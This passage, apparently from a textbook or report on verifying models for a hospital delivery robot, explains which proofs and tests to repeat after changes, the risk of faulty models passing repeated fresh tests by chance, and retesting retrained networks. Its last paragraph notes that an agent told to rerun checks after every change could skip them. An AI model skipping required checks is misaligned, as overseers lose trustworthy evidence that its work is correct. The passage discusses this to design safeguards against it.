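| Add a precondition to an action | Proofs that no plan can reach a forbidden state | Whether the robot can still complete every job |
| Remove a precondition or change an effect | The part of each proof that concerns the other actions, and stored plans that don't use this one | The proof for this action, stored plans that use it, and searches for forbidden states |
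| Add a lift link or a sample to the problem file | Proofs that each action preserves a condition | Whether the condition holds at the start, and searches for forbidden states |

A new precondition only rules plans out, so it can't create a route to a forbidden state. But it can make a job impossible. For example, a rule against riding the lift with an empty tray left the robot stuck in the laboratory. Someone also has to check that each new line in the model is true of the hospital.

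Repeating the acceptance test shows whether the correction fixed the cases that failed, but it adds little evidence about other errors. Only new games count towards *N* in the danger formula, so if the hospital checks a model on 40 recorded deliveries, corrects it and checks the same 40 again, *N* is still 40.

If the hospital keeps testing on fresh samples until a model passes, there is a different risk that a faulty one will pass by chance. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, each attempted correction was tested on 120 new random games. A model without the rule had a 4.6 per cent chance of passing each time. With up to seven rounds, its chance of passing at least once rose to about 28 per cent, and 6 of the 20 faulty models written by GPT-5.4-mini passed. The hospital should therefore set aside one sample and use it only once, after the last correction.

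Retraining a network can change any of its predictions, including those unrelated to the new data, so the auditor has to repeat all the tests. A retrained MuZero-style agent may also favour different actions, and He and colleagues found that such models are most accurate for the policy they trained with, so the auditor should draw new test sequences from the new policy. An auditor who uses probes should retrain them too, because the new network may represent the same fact with different numbers. For a language model, the auditor should also repeat the tests after changing the prompt, as the car wash question showed.

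Retesting can also be skipped. Rodionov's checked agent had instructions to run the checks after every change to its program, but nothing forced it to. The hospital could have the planner reject any file that isn't byte-for-byte identical to one that has passed. That would also catch the kind of mix-up that affected the Remote Agent, whose asteroid list in flight differed from the one on the test computer.
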